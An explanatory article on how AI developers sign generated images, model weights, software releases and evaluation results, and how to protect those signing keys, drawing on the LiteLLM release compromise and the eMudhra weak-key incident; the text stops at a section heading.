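# Protecting the signing keys behind AI provenance labels, model releases and evaluation results

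## What a signing key does and what its theft allows

A digital signature is a short piece of data that lets anyone check that a file came from a particular party and has not changed since that party signed it. AI developers sign the images their models generate, the software they ship and the model weights they release (the numbers that make up a trained model), and some evaluators sign their test results. The signer uses a private key, which is a secret number, and others check the signature with the matching public key, which the signer makes public. Anyone who can use the private key can sign as its owner.

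In October 2026 an intruder did this at LiteLLM, whose widely used AI gateway passes an application's requests to many companies' language models. LiteLLM later acknowledged that its release pipeline, the automated steps that turn source code into a published package, had built, signed and published a malicious version of its software. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traced the release to stolen access tokens for GitHub, where the company keeps its code. The package stayed on PyPI, the index from which Python programmers install software, for about two hours. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cited the security company Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads.

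### Hashing, signing and checking

The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, a collection of corrections to internet standards, reproduces test cases for a common signature method called Ed25519. One of them signs a file containing a single byte, hexadecimal 72, the code for the letter "r". The private key is 32 bytes long and begins 4ccd089b, the public key is also 32 bytes and begins 3d4017c3, and the signature is 64 bytes and begins 92a009a9. Programmers use such cases to check that their software works, since the same file and key must always give the same Ed25519 signature.

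The first ingredient is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. SHA-512, the hash function used in Ed25519, produces 64 bytes whether the input is the letter "r" or several hundred gigabytes of model weights.

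The second ingredient is a kind of multiplication that is hard to reverse. Ed25519 works with points on a curve, which a computer can add together and multiply by whole numbers. Everyone uses the same starting point, B. The software derives a secret number *a* from the private key and publishes the point A = *a*·B as the public key. Computing A takes a fraction of a second, but today's computers cannot feasibly work out *a* from A.

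To sign the one-byte file, the software takes three steps:

1. It hashes the file together with a further secret drawn from the private key. The result is a number *n*, good for this file only, and the software computes the point R = *n*·B.
2. It hashes R, A and the file together to get a number *h*.
3. It computes S = *n* + *h*·*a*. (The sum wraps round at a fixed, very large number, as hours do on a clock.)

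R and S together are the signature. Someone who wants to check it has the file, the signature and the public key. That person's software recomputes *h* and tests whether

S·B = R + *h*·A.

For an honest signature the two sides are equal, because S·B equals *n*·B + *h*·*a*·B, where *n*·B is R and *a*·B is A. Changing the "r" to an "s" changes *h*, so the equation fails. Making it hold again requires a new S, which can't be computed without *a*. Anyone who has *a* can compute a correct S for any file, and the equation holds regardless of who computed it, when or why.

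Other signing methods use different arithmetic. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, covers RSA, ECDSA and the family that includes Ed25519. With RSA and ECDSA, the software usually hashes the file first and signs the resulting digest. NIST warns that the security of all these methods depends on keeping the private key secret.

The same steps work for a whole model. The model-signing library that Google launched with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer treats a model as a directory of files, so one signing operation covers all of them. Google wants users to repeat the check each time somebody uploads the model to a model hub, a team picks it for an application, or another training run starts from it.

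### Certificates and trust lists

A successful signature check links a file to a public key but does not establish who owns the key. An impostor can generate a new key pair, sign a file with the private key and hand out the public key.

One remedy is to publish the public key somewhere that users already trust. LiteLLM did this for the container images (packaged copies of its software, ready to run) that it released from late October to mid-November 2026. Its *Docker Image Security Guide* links to a file holding the public key, at a fixed point in the history of its code repository, and gives the file's hash so that users can check it. This works for a careful engineer who deals with one supplier, but not for someone reading the news, who sees pictures from thousands of cameras and image generators.

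*Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) describes how a signer usually obtains and uses a certificate. The signer generates a pair of keys on a well-protected device and sends the public key to a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that others have agreed to trust. The CA confirms the signer's identity and returns a certificate, a statement signed with the CA's own key that this public key belongs to this party for a stated period. A checking program then uses the public key in the certificate to verify the file's signature, and the CA's public key to verify the certificate. This chain ends at a trust list, the set of authorities that the program accepts without further proof. Cooper and colleagues point out that an entry on such a list is only as reliable as the way it was installed, stored and managed.

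Web browsers have worked like this for decades. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) uses the same kind of certificate for Content Credentials, its signed records of where a media file came from. But it keeps its own trust list, because it is concerned with who may vouch for a file's origin. According to C2PA (2025), the list dates from January 2024 and was unofficial and internal until the coalition opened a conformance programme, through which any CA that meets its policy can join.

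C2PA's validators, the programs that check Content Credentials, grade each record. A record is "well-formed" if the program can read it without errors, "valid" if the signature matches and the certificate has not expired or been revoked, and "trusted" if the certificate also traces back to an authority on the trust list. An impostor who makes his own certificate can reach "valid" but not "trusted", provided the validator works correctly. One of the likely attacks C2PA lists is a self-made certificate that exploits a bug in this check.

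If a certificate authority (CA) issues a certificate in a developer's name to a fraudster, the fraudster can sign as the developer without stealing the developer's key. C2PA and Cooper and colleagues both treat this as a separate threat, and developers cannot prevent it by protecting their own private keys.

### Expiry, timestamps and revocation

Every certificate expires at a stated time, which may be minutes or years after it is issued. The keyless signing that LiteLLM has since adopted uses certificates that last minutes. Expiry limits how long a forgotten or stolen key stays useful. It is also a nuisance, because people should be able to check a news photograph long after the camera's certificate has expired.

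Trusted timestamps solve this. A timestamp authority, a third party with its own key and certificate, signs a statement that a particular signature existed at a particular time. A validator can then check whether the signer's certificate was valid at that time, and C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification allows this check indefinitely. A camera working offline can add the timestamp later, as long as its certificate has not yet expired.

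A timestamp shows only that something existed by a certain date, not when it was made. C2PA gives the example of a video of someone making an important statement. An attacker replaces the original timestamp with a new one obtained after a related event, so that the person seems to have known about the event when they spoke.

A CA revokes a certificate by announcing, before it expires, that it should no longer be trusted. Programs that check signatures learn of the revocation either by asking the CA or by reading a status reply that the signer fetched and stored in the file. C2PA recommends storing the reply, which saves the reader's program an online request. However, a thief who signs before anyone notices the theft can also store a genuine "good" reply, and a program that relies on that reply alone will accept the forgery.

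Timestamps make revocation more precise, because the owner can disown only the signatures made after the theft. LiteLLM set such a cutoff manually after October, telling users to trust its old key only on images published before the malicious release. The thief cannot easily backdate a signature to before the cutoff, since the date comes from the timestamp authority. But the owner has to know when the theft happened, because a cutoff set too late accepts forgeries and one set too early rejects legitimate signatures. Where a certificate offers no means of revocation, C2PA's fallback is to remove the certificate authority from the trust list, which invalidates every record that depends on that authority.

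### A copied key, a misused key and a key that was never secret

A thief who copies a signing key can sign on their own machine, as often as they like, without leaving any trace in the owner's logs. According to C2PA's analysis, the forged records pass validation, and the thief can continue until news of the key's revocation reaches the people checking the records. The thief can impersonate only the owner of that key.

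An attacker can also misuse a key without stealing it, by getting the owner's system to sign something it shouldn't. C2PA gives the example of a camera maker whose cameras sign facts about the hardware and the moment of capture. An attacker inserts a statement about the photographer's identity into the signing process, and viewers assume that the manufacturer checked it. The attacker needs continued access to the signing system. Each request passes through the owner's machines, where it may leave a trace, and locking the attacker out prevents further forgeries. Secure key storage does little to prevent this misuse. A hardware security module, which signs on request and is built never to release its keys, prevents copying but will sign malware for anyone whose request looks authorised.

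Outsiders see a bad file with a valid signature whether an intruder stole the key or misused the pipeline, and the owner may not be sure which happened. Jensen and Wang describe an intruder who misused the pipeline. LiteLLM still assumed that every key and token it owned had leaked, and replaced its signing key two days after the release.

Some keys were never secret. The private key for the one-byte file above is printed in a public standard, which does no harm because everyone knows it is a test value. But if a developer copied it into a real product, anyone who read the standard could sign as that product. Default keys that ship inside software have the same flaw. Outsiders can also work out a key that was badly generated or badly used. If the random numbers behind it are predictable, they can generate the same key themselves, and if faulty software uses the same *n* to sign two different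 files, they can calculate *a* from the two signatures. None of these cases involves a break-in, so there is no intrusion to detect and no date of theft from which to revoke, and every signature the key has ever made is in doubt.

### Access tokens and watermark secrets

People also use "key" for other secrets, such as access tokens, which are strings that a server accepts in place of a login. An access token lets its holder act on that server, for instance by publishing a package under a company's name, but it does not cryptographically sign the package. LiteLLM suffered this kind of unauthorized publishing in March 2026, when malicious versions appeared on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* named a maintainer's compromised account as the probable route. PyPI quarantined the versions after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates*.

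In principle, signatures protect against this sort of attack, because a thief with only a publishing token cannot sign a file, and users who check signatures will reject it. This works only if stealing one secret does not let the thief use the other. In October, the stolen tokens could trigger the pipeline that did the signing, so signatures gave no protection. A signing key is also harder to revoke than a token, because one server can cancel a token at once, but every program that might check a signature has to be told that the key is bad.

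A watermark is a faint pattern that a generator hides in the content itself, in pixel values or word choices. In the usual designs, the same secret both places the pattern and detects it, so a developer can publish its public key for checking signatures but must keep its watermark secret private, normally by running detection as a service. Anyone who obtains the secret can add the mark to a real photograph and make it pass for AI output. Watermarks have no certificates or expiry dates, and a developer that changes the secret must keep the old one to recognise content it marked earlier. In Content Credentials, the watermark only holds an identifier, which software can use to look up a signed record that has been separated from its file, as often happens when social media platforms resize pictures.

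### What a valid signature leaves open

C2PA states explicitly that Content Credentials do not indicate whether a picture is true, even when the signature is valid. It gives the example of a photograph of a high-definition television. The camera correctly signs what came through its lens, but the viewer mistakes the broadcast image for a real event. A missing signature also proves little, because anyone can strip the record from a file, and C2PA offers no protection against complete removal.

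A signature also does not make a model safe. Google writes that signing, with checks at every step, guarantees that each user can trust the model, assuming that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. "Trust" here has to mean only that the user gets the weights the developer produced. If someone poisoned the training data, the developer will have unknowingly signed a poisoned model.

Cooper and colleagues write that a signature identifies who was in control of the code when it was signed. For every kind of signing, this holds only if the signer's computers are uncompromised. Otherwise the signature identifies only whose key was used, and in LiteLLM's case the company's key was used to sign an intruder's code. NIST values signatures partly as evidence to a third party that the signatory cannot easily disown, but an owner who can point to a stolen key has a ready excuse for disowning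 a file that it did sign.

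## Listing the keys an AI developer depends on

A company that offers an image generator, a downloadable model and a desktop app will probably sign each of them with a different key. It also depends on keys that belong to others, such as those of the certificate authority that certifies its identity. Before it can protect these keys, the company needs a list of what each one signs, who holds it, who checks its signatures and what someone could do with a forged signature.

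### Content Credentials

C2PA calls the signed record of a media file a manifest. A manifest has three parts. Assertions are statements about the file, for example that a program created or edited it. The claim ties the assertions together by listing a hash of each one. The software that produced the record signs the claim with its owner's private key, and the result is the claim signature.

C2PA defines 20 standard assertions and lets companies add their own. Every manifest must contain at least two assertions. One lists the actions the signer says it performed on the file. The other, the "hard binding", usually holds a hash of the file, so that a genuine manifest won't match if someone attaches it to a different picture. When the manifest is inside the picture file, the hash skips the manifest's bytes, because a file can't contain its own hash. C2PA allows five kinds of hard binding, partly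 because some devices don't have enough memory to hold a whole file at once.

Suppose an image generator makes a picture of a harbour. Its software hashes the picture, writes a set of assertions, puts their hashes in a claim and signs the claim. One of the assertions, the hard binding, contains the picture's hash. A reader's validator checks the signature on the claim, compares the assertions with the hashes in the claim, and compares the picture with the hash in the hard binding. If someone has brightened the picture, the last comparison fails. A forger could put the new picture's hash into the hard binding, but that assertion would no longer match the claim. Correcting the claim would invalidate the signature, and the forger can't make a new one without the private key.

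The validator uses the trust list to decide whether to trust the signer. To get a certificate that validators will trust, the maker of a generator signs a legal agreement with C2PA and submits evidence about its product. The certificate authority examines the product's design and its state at the time of the examination, then records a security level in the certificate. The level depends partly on how well the maker protects its signing key.

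One picture can involve several keys. An editing program that changes the harbour picture can add a new manifest that lists the original as an "ingredient", together with the result of checking the original's record. C2PA distinguishes parent ingredients, such as the picture before editing, from components, such as a clip inside a longer video, and inputs, such as the prompt given to an image generator. A picture that has passed through three companies' tools may therefore carry signatures from three keys, only one of which belongs to the AI developer.

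OpenAI has attached Content Credentials to generated images since 2024, starting with DALL·E 3. It announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it had joined C2PA's list of conforming generators. OpenAI now puts the credentials in images from ChatGPT and its API, except those from a few models it plans to retire, and in PDFs from supported tools. Its audio carries only a watermark. Anyone can upload a file to a public OpenAI page that checks for a watermark or a trusted manifest associated with OpenAI.

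A thief who stole an image generator's signing key could sign a genuine photograph as AI output. If the key were OpenAI's, the company's checking page would presumably report that one of its tools had probably processed the photograph, and a politician caught on camera would have what looks like cryptographic proof that the picture was fake. The missing watermark might reveal the forgery, but OpenAI warns that cropping and compression can make a watermark undetectable. Passing off an invented scene as a camera original would be hard, at least with viewers who look at the signer's name, because the certificate names an AI company. Someone who steals a camera maker's or newspaper's key, however, can give an AI image the history of a real photograph.

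### Model files

The signing library that Google launched with NVIDIA and HiddenLayer uses a format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), named after the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), the signer's software hashes every file, lists the hashes, and signs the list. It saves the result in a separate signature file, so the model itself stays unchanged.

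For a made-up model with three files, the list would look something like this, with the hashes cut short:

| File | Hash |
|---|---|
| config.json | 5e1c07… |
| tokenizer.json | a9043d… |
| weights.safetensors | 27fb86… |

The developer signs these three lines, which takes the same effort whether the weights fill one gigabyte or five hundred. A user who downloads the model checks the signature on the list, then hashes the three files and compares the results with the list. If an attacker has changed some weights, the third hash won't match, and if the attacker has also edited the list, the signature check will fail.

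Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates signing on IBM's Granite 3.2 2B model. The user signs the model, verifies the signature, then deletes the configuration file, and the next check fails with a "signature mismatch" error. Red Hat argues that signing each file separately would be weaker, because someone could combine validly signed files from different releases into a model that nobody intended. Signing the whole release as a single block is inconvenient because the developer has to process all of it again after a small change to one file. If the developer instead signs a list of file hashes, they can rehash the changed file and sign the new list.

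The signer can choose among several kinds of key. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the open-source tool that implements the format, covers these:

- **A stored key.** The developer generates a key pair and publishes the public key, as LiteLLM did for its container images.
- **A certificate.** The developer signs with a private key whose certificate comes from a CA, or from the developer itself. Users check the certificate chain.
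- **A hardware device.** The private key stays on a device such as a hardware security module, which the tool reaches through a common interface called PKCS #11. Users still check with an ordinary public key.
- **Sigstore**, the default. Sigstore is a free signing service. The signer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, or an automated pipeline proves its own identity, and the service issues a short-lived certificate for that identity. Users check that the right identity signed, and the developer has no lasting private key to store.

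In every case, the user has to know in advance who should have signed. In the Granite demonstration, an ordinary user with a GitHub login signs IBM's model, and the signature is valid. The tool therefore has no default for verification, and the user must supply the expected key, certificate or identity.

### Who signs model releases

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and the catalogue marks them with a "Signed" badge. These include models that other companies trained. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* uses a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 as its example. A successful check shows that NVIDIA published the files and doesn't involve Meta's keys.

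NVIDIA also instructs users to download one public certificate from the catalogue service and check the model against it. Someone who stole the corresponding private key could probably sign an altered version of any model in the catalogue. An intruder who controlled the catalogue service wouldn't need the key, because they could replace the model, signature and certificate together. Only users who had saved an earlier copy of the certificate would notice. Cooper and colleagues pointed out this weakness in trust lists generally.

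IBM signs its Granite models, including all the Granite 4.0 checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) on Hugging Face, according to its *Granite 4 bets big on small models*. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives two ways to check the signatures. For versions up to 4.2, the user checks for a Sigstore signature tied to an IBM email identity. From version 5.0 on, the user checks a certificate that leads back to DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority. DigiCert has many customers, so a chain ending there would not by itself identify IBM. IBM also publishes the fingerprints (hashes) of the certificates that the user should see. IBM therefore has to protect a login for the older models and a private key for the newer ones, and both belong on its list for as long as people download the older models. IBM still calls the feature experimental.

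OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes another arrangement, which Google has prototyped with Kaggle, its hub for models and datasets. Authors upload models as usual, and the hub signs each one in the background with a short-lived certificate for the uploader's account, so authors have no key to lose. But someone who took over an account could presumably upload a bad model and get a valid signature for it, so the account login belongs on the list in place of the author's key.

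These arrangements also differ in when the signing happens. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), written by the signing tool's developers, criticizes the lack of any indication on hubs that an uploaded model matches what came out of training, and calls for model developers to sign during training. NVIDIA signs just before publishing and the Kaggle prototype signs at upload, so in both cases weights that an intruder had altered earlier would still be signed.

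It is hard to say how common signing is outside these companies. The best count, in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024), covers signatures only up to the end of 2023, including those in 128,338 Hugging Face repositories. Hugging Face lets users sign commits (individual changes to a repository), so a model can contain both signed and unsigned changes. Only 20.2% of the signatures there were good, against 50.2% on PyPI and 68.5% on Maven Central, the main index for Java packages. These percentages count only existing signatures, so they leave out everyone who never signed. The Hugging Face figure also relies on the site's own "verified" label, because the site did not publish the public keys that outsiders would have needed to check its users' signatures.

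Nobody seems to have repeated the count for OMS signatures, and Hugging Face has changed a lot. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) counted 2,942,466 public model records, about 60% of them from 2025 or 2026.

The 2024 study by Schorlemmer and colleagues is more useful on why people sign. Maven Central has required signatures since 2005, and nearly all its packages have them. PyPI played down signatures in 2018, and its signing rate fell. The study found no effect on signing from famous attacks such as SolarWinds, in which intruders slipped malicious code into a widely used network-management product. Maintainers who signed once tended to keep signing. If models are like packages in this respect, Hugging Face's rules will matter more than the next incident or the next standard.

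### Who checks model signatures, and which copy they check

A signature protects only the people who check it. Many companies run their models on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a cluster of machines. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, explains that operators can set up an admission controller, which checks the signature on a container image before the program starts. But the model usually isn't in the image. The program downloads it from cloud storage or a hub after that check, so if someone has tampered with the storage, the system starts up and serves the altered weights.

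Speed is a weak reason to skip the check. Kliukovkin tested artifacts of up to 140 gigabytes, the size of a 70-billion-parameter model, and found that hashing the files while they download adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing them in a separate pass afterwards adds up to 53%. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into the download step of KServe, a widely used platform for serving models. This was still a proposal in July 2026.

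People who run models on their own computers typically use a quantized copy, whose weights have been rounded to fewer bits so that the model fits into less memory. A third party usually makes this copy, and the developer's signature covers only the original files. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) tests whether an outsider could repeat the rounding and get exactly the same file, which would link the copy to the signed original. It examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantized copies, and was able to assess 198. None of the 198 passed, because none recorded the compiler and processor settings that the conversion depends on.

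Some of the copies can still be reproduced, though. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild files from four of the repositories. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in a common four-bit format. When they added two missing details, a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact rounding recipe, they rebuilt seven of the eight files they targeted identically on ordinary PC processors. So the missing link is largely a record-keeping problem.

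Liu and Tsai argue that a converter's signature on a quantized copy identifies the converter but doesn't show that the conversion was honest, because a dishonest converter can validly sign a copy with a backdoor in it. They want converters to sign a statement of every input they used, so that others can repeat the work. Even this would miss one attack, in which the original weights look harmless and the fault appears only after rounding, because an honest conversion would produce the same fault.

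A developer's list should name the original release as what its key protects. Whoever makes a quantized copy holds any key for that copy, and the developer can't revoke it.

### Apps, packages and containers

Apple's and Microsoft's operating systems check the signatures on desktop apps that people download, and warn users about apps from unknown signers or refuse to open them. Android checks that an update comes from the same signer as the version already on the phone. On Google's Play store, Google holds the signing key for most new apps, while the developer keeps a separate key for uploading. An attacker who forged the signature on an AI company's app could distribute malware under the company's name, and the operating system would display that name to users.

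Schorlemmer and colleagues distinguish packages signed by the maintainer from those signed on arrival by the registry, the site that distributes them. If the maintainer signs, users can detect tampering at the registry, but each maintainer has a key to protect. Registry signing is less work for maintainers but requires users to trust the registry. Either way, users often have to check the signature themselves, and they may not bother. PyPI dropped its old signature system in 2023, when many of the signatures on it could not be checked. For container images, Kliukovkin describes admission controllers that can refuse unsigned images if the operator configures them to.

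### Tool calls, evaluation results and watermarks

Some providers also sign a running model's requests to use tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of possible controls on deployed AI, found that two of four large vendors, Anthropic and Google, do this. Only the provider can check these signatures, so a customer can't use them to prove anything to an outsider. If the key leaked, a forger could invent a tool request that the provider would accept as coming from its own model. The provider could replace the key without telling anyone, since nobody else relies on it.

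Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes going much further and signing every output so that customers can check it. The scheme needs a root key that lasts years, a key for each model family that lasts months, and a key for each deployment that lasts days or weeks. The proposal is one author's draft internet standard, which expired in October 2026, but it gives an idea of how quickly the list of keys could grow.

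An evaluator signs a statement that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. The evaluator normally holds the key, although some schemes also rely on a key inside the processor that ran the test. Customers, regulators and other developers check the signature, and a developer with a forged one could show them a safety result that no evaluator produced. The statement should identify the model by its hash, because a name can cover several versions. Quantized copies have different hashes from the original, so a result for the original weights does not carry over to them.

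Watermark secrets belong on the list even though they aren't used to sign anything. OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain, prepares several adjusted versions of the model's probabilities for the next word and uses a secret key to pick one at each step. A detector needs the same key to check whether the words follow the pattern more often than chance, so every additional detector is another place from which the key can leak. OpenAI considers applications for access to its text detector from research institutions and similar bodies case by case. It has described how textGrain works in a technical report and plans to release the technology as open source, so the key is what it has to keep secret. For images and audio, OpenAI uses SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, so its list should also record which company holds which secrets.

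### An inventory

The table lists these keys alongside the outside keys that a developer relies on. The last column shows whether anyone can withdraw trust from each key, but not how long the withdrawal takes to reach the programs that check signatures. That can take much longer than the withdrawal itself.

| Key | Who holds it | Who checks | Harm if forged | Can anyone revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
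| Content Credentials signing key | Company that runs the generator | Validators, and platforms that use them | A real photograph passes as AI output, or offensive content appears to come from the developer | Yes, the CA can revoke the certificate |
| CA key behind Content Credentials | The CA | Validators, through the trust list | An impostor gets certificates in any developer's name | C2PA can remove the CA from its list, which also affects honest signers |
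| Timestamp key | Timestamp authority | Validators, through a separate trust list | A new signature looks old | C2PA can remove the authority from its list |
| Model signing key without a certificate | Developer or model hub | Users who run the signing tool | Altered weights pass as the real release | No central way; the owner has to tell users |
| Model signing key with a certificate | Developer or model hub | Users who run the signing tool | Altered weights pass as the real release | Yes if a CA issued it, provided that users' tools look for revocations |
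| Login used for keyless signing | The person, pipeline or hub account that logs in | Users who run the signing tool | Altered weights pass as the real release | Certificates expire in minutes; the owner must lock the intruder out |
| App signing key | Developer, or Google for many Android apps | The operating system | Malware arrives as an official app or update | Usually on Apple and Windows systems; Android apps normally use self-made certificates, which no CA can revoke |
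| Package or container signing key | Developer or registry | Users, or an admission controller | Malicious software passes as an official release | Depends on the signing method |
| Tool-call key | Model provider | The same provider | The provider accepts an invented tool request | Yes, the provider can simply replace it |
| Evaluation signing key | Evaluator, sometimes with a processor maker | Customers, regulators, other developers | A model appears to have passed a test | Depends on the signing method |
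| Watermark secret | Developer, and anyone who runs a detector | The same parties | Human work appears to come from an AI | No; a new secret protects only new content |

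## Generating keys and removing default ones

A signing key protects nothing if outsiders can guess it or look it up. Guessable keys come from mistakes in key generation. The worst recent case, at the Indian certificate authority eMudhra, went unreported for 535 days. Keys that outsiders can look up are usually default keys that nobody replaced before a product went into service.

### Random numbers

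Software should pick a private key at random from a range too large for anyone to search. It normally asks the operating system for random bytes, which the operating system derives from unpredictable events such as the exact timing of hardware signals. If a program gets too little of this randomness, the key looks normal and works, but it comes from a set of possible keys small enough to search.

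In 2006 a developer at Debian, which publishes a popular version of Linux, removed some code from the cryptography library OpenSSL because a debugging tool had flagged it. After that, new keys varied almost only with the number the system assigned to the running program, which usually went no higher than 32,768. Until someone noticed in 2008, everybody who used the altered library to generate the same type and size of key on the same kind of machine got one of about 32,768 keys.

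Small devices can also generate weak keys. In *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012) collected public keys from across the internet and worked out the private keys of 0.5% of the servers offering encrypted web connections. An RSA public key is the product of two secret prime numbers, and if two devices' keys share one prime, anyone can calculate both private keys. Most of the vulnerable devices were routers and similar hardware that had generated a key when they first started up, before they had gathered any randomness. A camera that makes its own key for Content Credentials could have the same flaw.

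### Ceremonies and tests

For most signing keys, it is enough for an authorised engineer to use a well-maintained tool on a well-protected machine. When many people will rely on a key for years, the owner usually holds a key ceremony. Several people, none of whom can complete the process alone, follow a written script in a secure room while witnesses watch and someone records each step. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, streams its ceremonies for the key at the top of the domain name system. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities (CAs) and browser makers agree on rules for web certificates, requires an auditor to witness the ceremony for a root key, the key at the top of a CA's chain, or review a recording of it. The rules only recommend this for a CA's own intermediate keys, which sit one level down and sign customers' certificates.

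Witnesses can confirm that the staff followed the script, but they can't easily tell whether the script is any good. So the owner also needs to test the key itself:

- Sign a test file with the private key and check the signature with the public key. This catches a damaged or mismatched pair.
- Record a hash of the public key as soon as the device has generated it, and compare it with the public key in the finished certificate. This catches a substitution.
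- Run the public key through a program that looks for known weaknesses.

eMudhra's weak keys would have passed the signing test. Either of the others could have caught them, if the program in the last one looked for very small keys.

### How eMudhra certified eight one-byte keys

eMudhra sells certificates through companies in India, the United States and the Netherlands, and the major browsers trusted it. On 30 April 2025 its staff held a ceremony to generate keys for 16 intermediate CAs, eight of them ECDSA keys and eight RSA keys. They used hardware security modules (HSMs) from the manufacturer Utimaco, but the company wanted the keys to end up in modules from another manufacturer, Crypto4A, at its American and European sites. HSMs make it hard to move keys between brands, so eMudhra's own team wrote a Python script to do it.

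According to eMudhra's incident report, as described in The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026), the day went like this:

1. The Utimaco modules generated 16 proper keys.
2. As a rehearsal for the move, the script encrypted each key for transport and decrypted it again. For this the staff had switched off the mode that holds the module to US government standards, under an approved exception.
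3. The script then read each private key out of the module into the memory of the ceremony computer and rebuilt the key from that copy.
4. For the eight ECDSA keys, a single faulty line kept only the first byte of the private key and dropped the rest.
5. The rebuilt key had almost the same label as the original, and the weak copy went off for certification.

A byte has 256 possible values, and zero can't serve as a key, so each weak key was one of at most 255 numbers. The keys should have been chosen at random from the roughly 10^115 values that the P-384 curve allows. Even the best known attack on a properly generated P-384 key takes more than 10^57 steps. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, worked out all eight private keys, which ranged from 4 to 237, on a laptop in under a second.

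ECDSA computes public keys in the same way as Ed25519, so one of the public keys that eMudhra had certified was 4·B. Helme points out that this is a valid point on the curve. The certificate had the right format, the signatures verified, and only a test for small numbers would have revealed the problem. Automated format checks found nothing, and neither did two annual audits under WebTrust, the usual scheme for certificate authorities. Another CA, Sectigo, cross-signed all eight in May 2025, so software trusting Sectigo's root would accept them too.

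eMudhra says the HSMs worked correctly and blames its script and its process controls. That seems right, but it leaves open why the company needed a script that handled unprotected private keys. Hochstein (2026), in *Constraints and production pressure at eMudhra*, concentrates on the constraints the engineers faced and how these shaped their decisions at the time. Generating the keys directly on the modules that would use them would presumably have avoided the whole transfer.

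### The warnings before October 2026

eMudhra had a clue within weeks. Every CA publishes signed lists of the certificates it has revoked. On 29 May 2025 eMudhra published such lists for six of the eight weak CAs, and their signatures did not verify. Sectigo sent a warning on 3 June, but eMudhra's mail filter quarantined it, and staff only saw a second message two days later. They published corrected lists on 6 June.

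In Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2025), the company blamed a manual process that had used the wrong key. It signed the lists again with the weak keys, which matched the certificates. The earlier signatures had presumably come from the strong originals. Nobody seems to have asked why a second set of keys with nearly the same names existed. eMudhra automated the process and added a check that every new signature verifies, but signatures made with a one-byte key also pass that check. The bug was marked as resolved.

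*How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key* (Hanno, 2026) describes another chance to find the key, in November 2025. Hanno develops badkeys, a tool that tests public keys for known flaws. Theo Buehler, a contributor, suggested that it check for elliptic-curve keys made from small numbers. Hanno liked the idea and already had a script that generated such keys for values up to 16. He also regularly scanned every certificate in the public database of CAs, so adding the script's output to the tool's blocklist would have exposed the key with the value 4. But he wanted a more elegant method that could cover many more small values, and he was busy with other work.

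The other work found a similar flaw in the Linux version of CompleteFTP, a file-transfer program, which had been generating RSA keys with the public and private numbers swapped. The private number was 65537, which nearly everyone uses as the public one. Many people have searched since October for more elliptic-curve keys like eMudhra's, but Hanno knows of no other report of one in real use. A few exist as test values, including P-384 keys with the values 2 and 3 in the source code of Google's cryptography library.

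### The browsers' response and what remained exposed

On 17 October 2026 a researcher known only as Wayne reported the eight keys to the browser makers and eMudhra. As proof, he signed the sentence "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each key. According to The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026), Chrome's team got the report at 18:05 UTC and had blocked the six website CAs by 19:45. Mozilla got it at 20:06 and finished blocking them in Firefox at 22:59. Chrome blocked the public keys themselves, so its block also covered the copies that Sectigo had signed. eMudhra revoked the eight certificates the next day. Apple's block followed on the 19th and Microsoft's on the 20th, according to Jackson's *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026).

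Anyone who had guessed one of the six website keys before then could have issued a certificate for any website. Chrome has some protection because it accepts website certificates only if they appear in public transparency logs. None from the six CAs had appeared there, so Chrome and other browsers with the same rule could not have accepted a forgery. The other two keys belonged to code-signing CAs, and anyone who had guessed one could have issued a certificate in the name of any software company, including an AI developer.

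Much other software has no such protection. Helme lists curl, Python, Node, Go, Java and package managers, which by default trust a stored list of CAs without checking revocations or transparency logs. He singles out build pipelines, which use this software to download components while holding cloud credentials and signing keys. An AI developer that had never bought anything from eMudhra could have been exposed through its own build machines. It had to wait for each supplier to update its list, and on 20 October Jackson's page still listed the Node.js fix as pending.

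It is unclear whether anyone used the keys before Wayne reported them. eMudhra found no evidence of misuse, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026), but someone who guessed a key on their own computer would leave no evidence at eMudhra. On 30 October, ten days after the keys became public knowledge, Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) reported signs of attempted exploitation.

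### Eight more authorities

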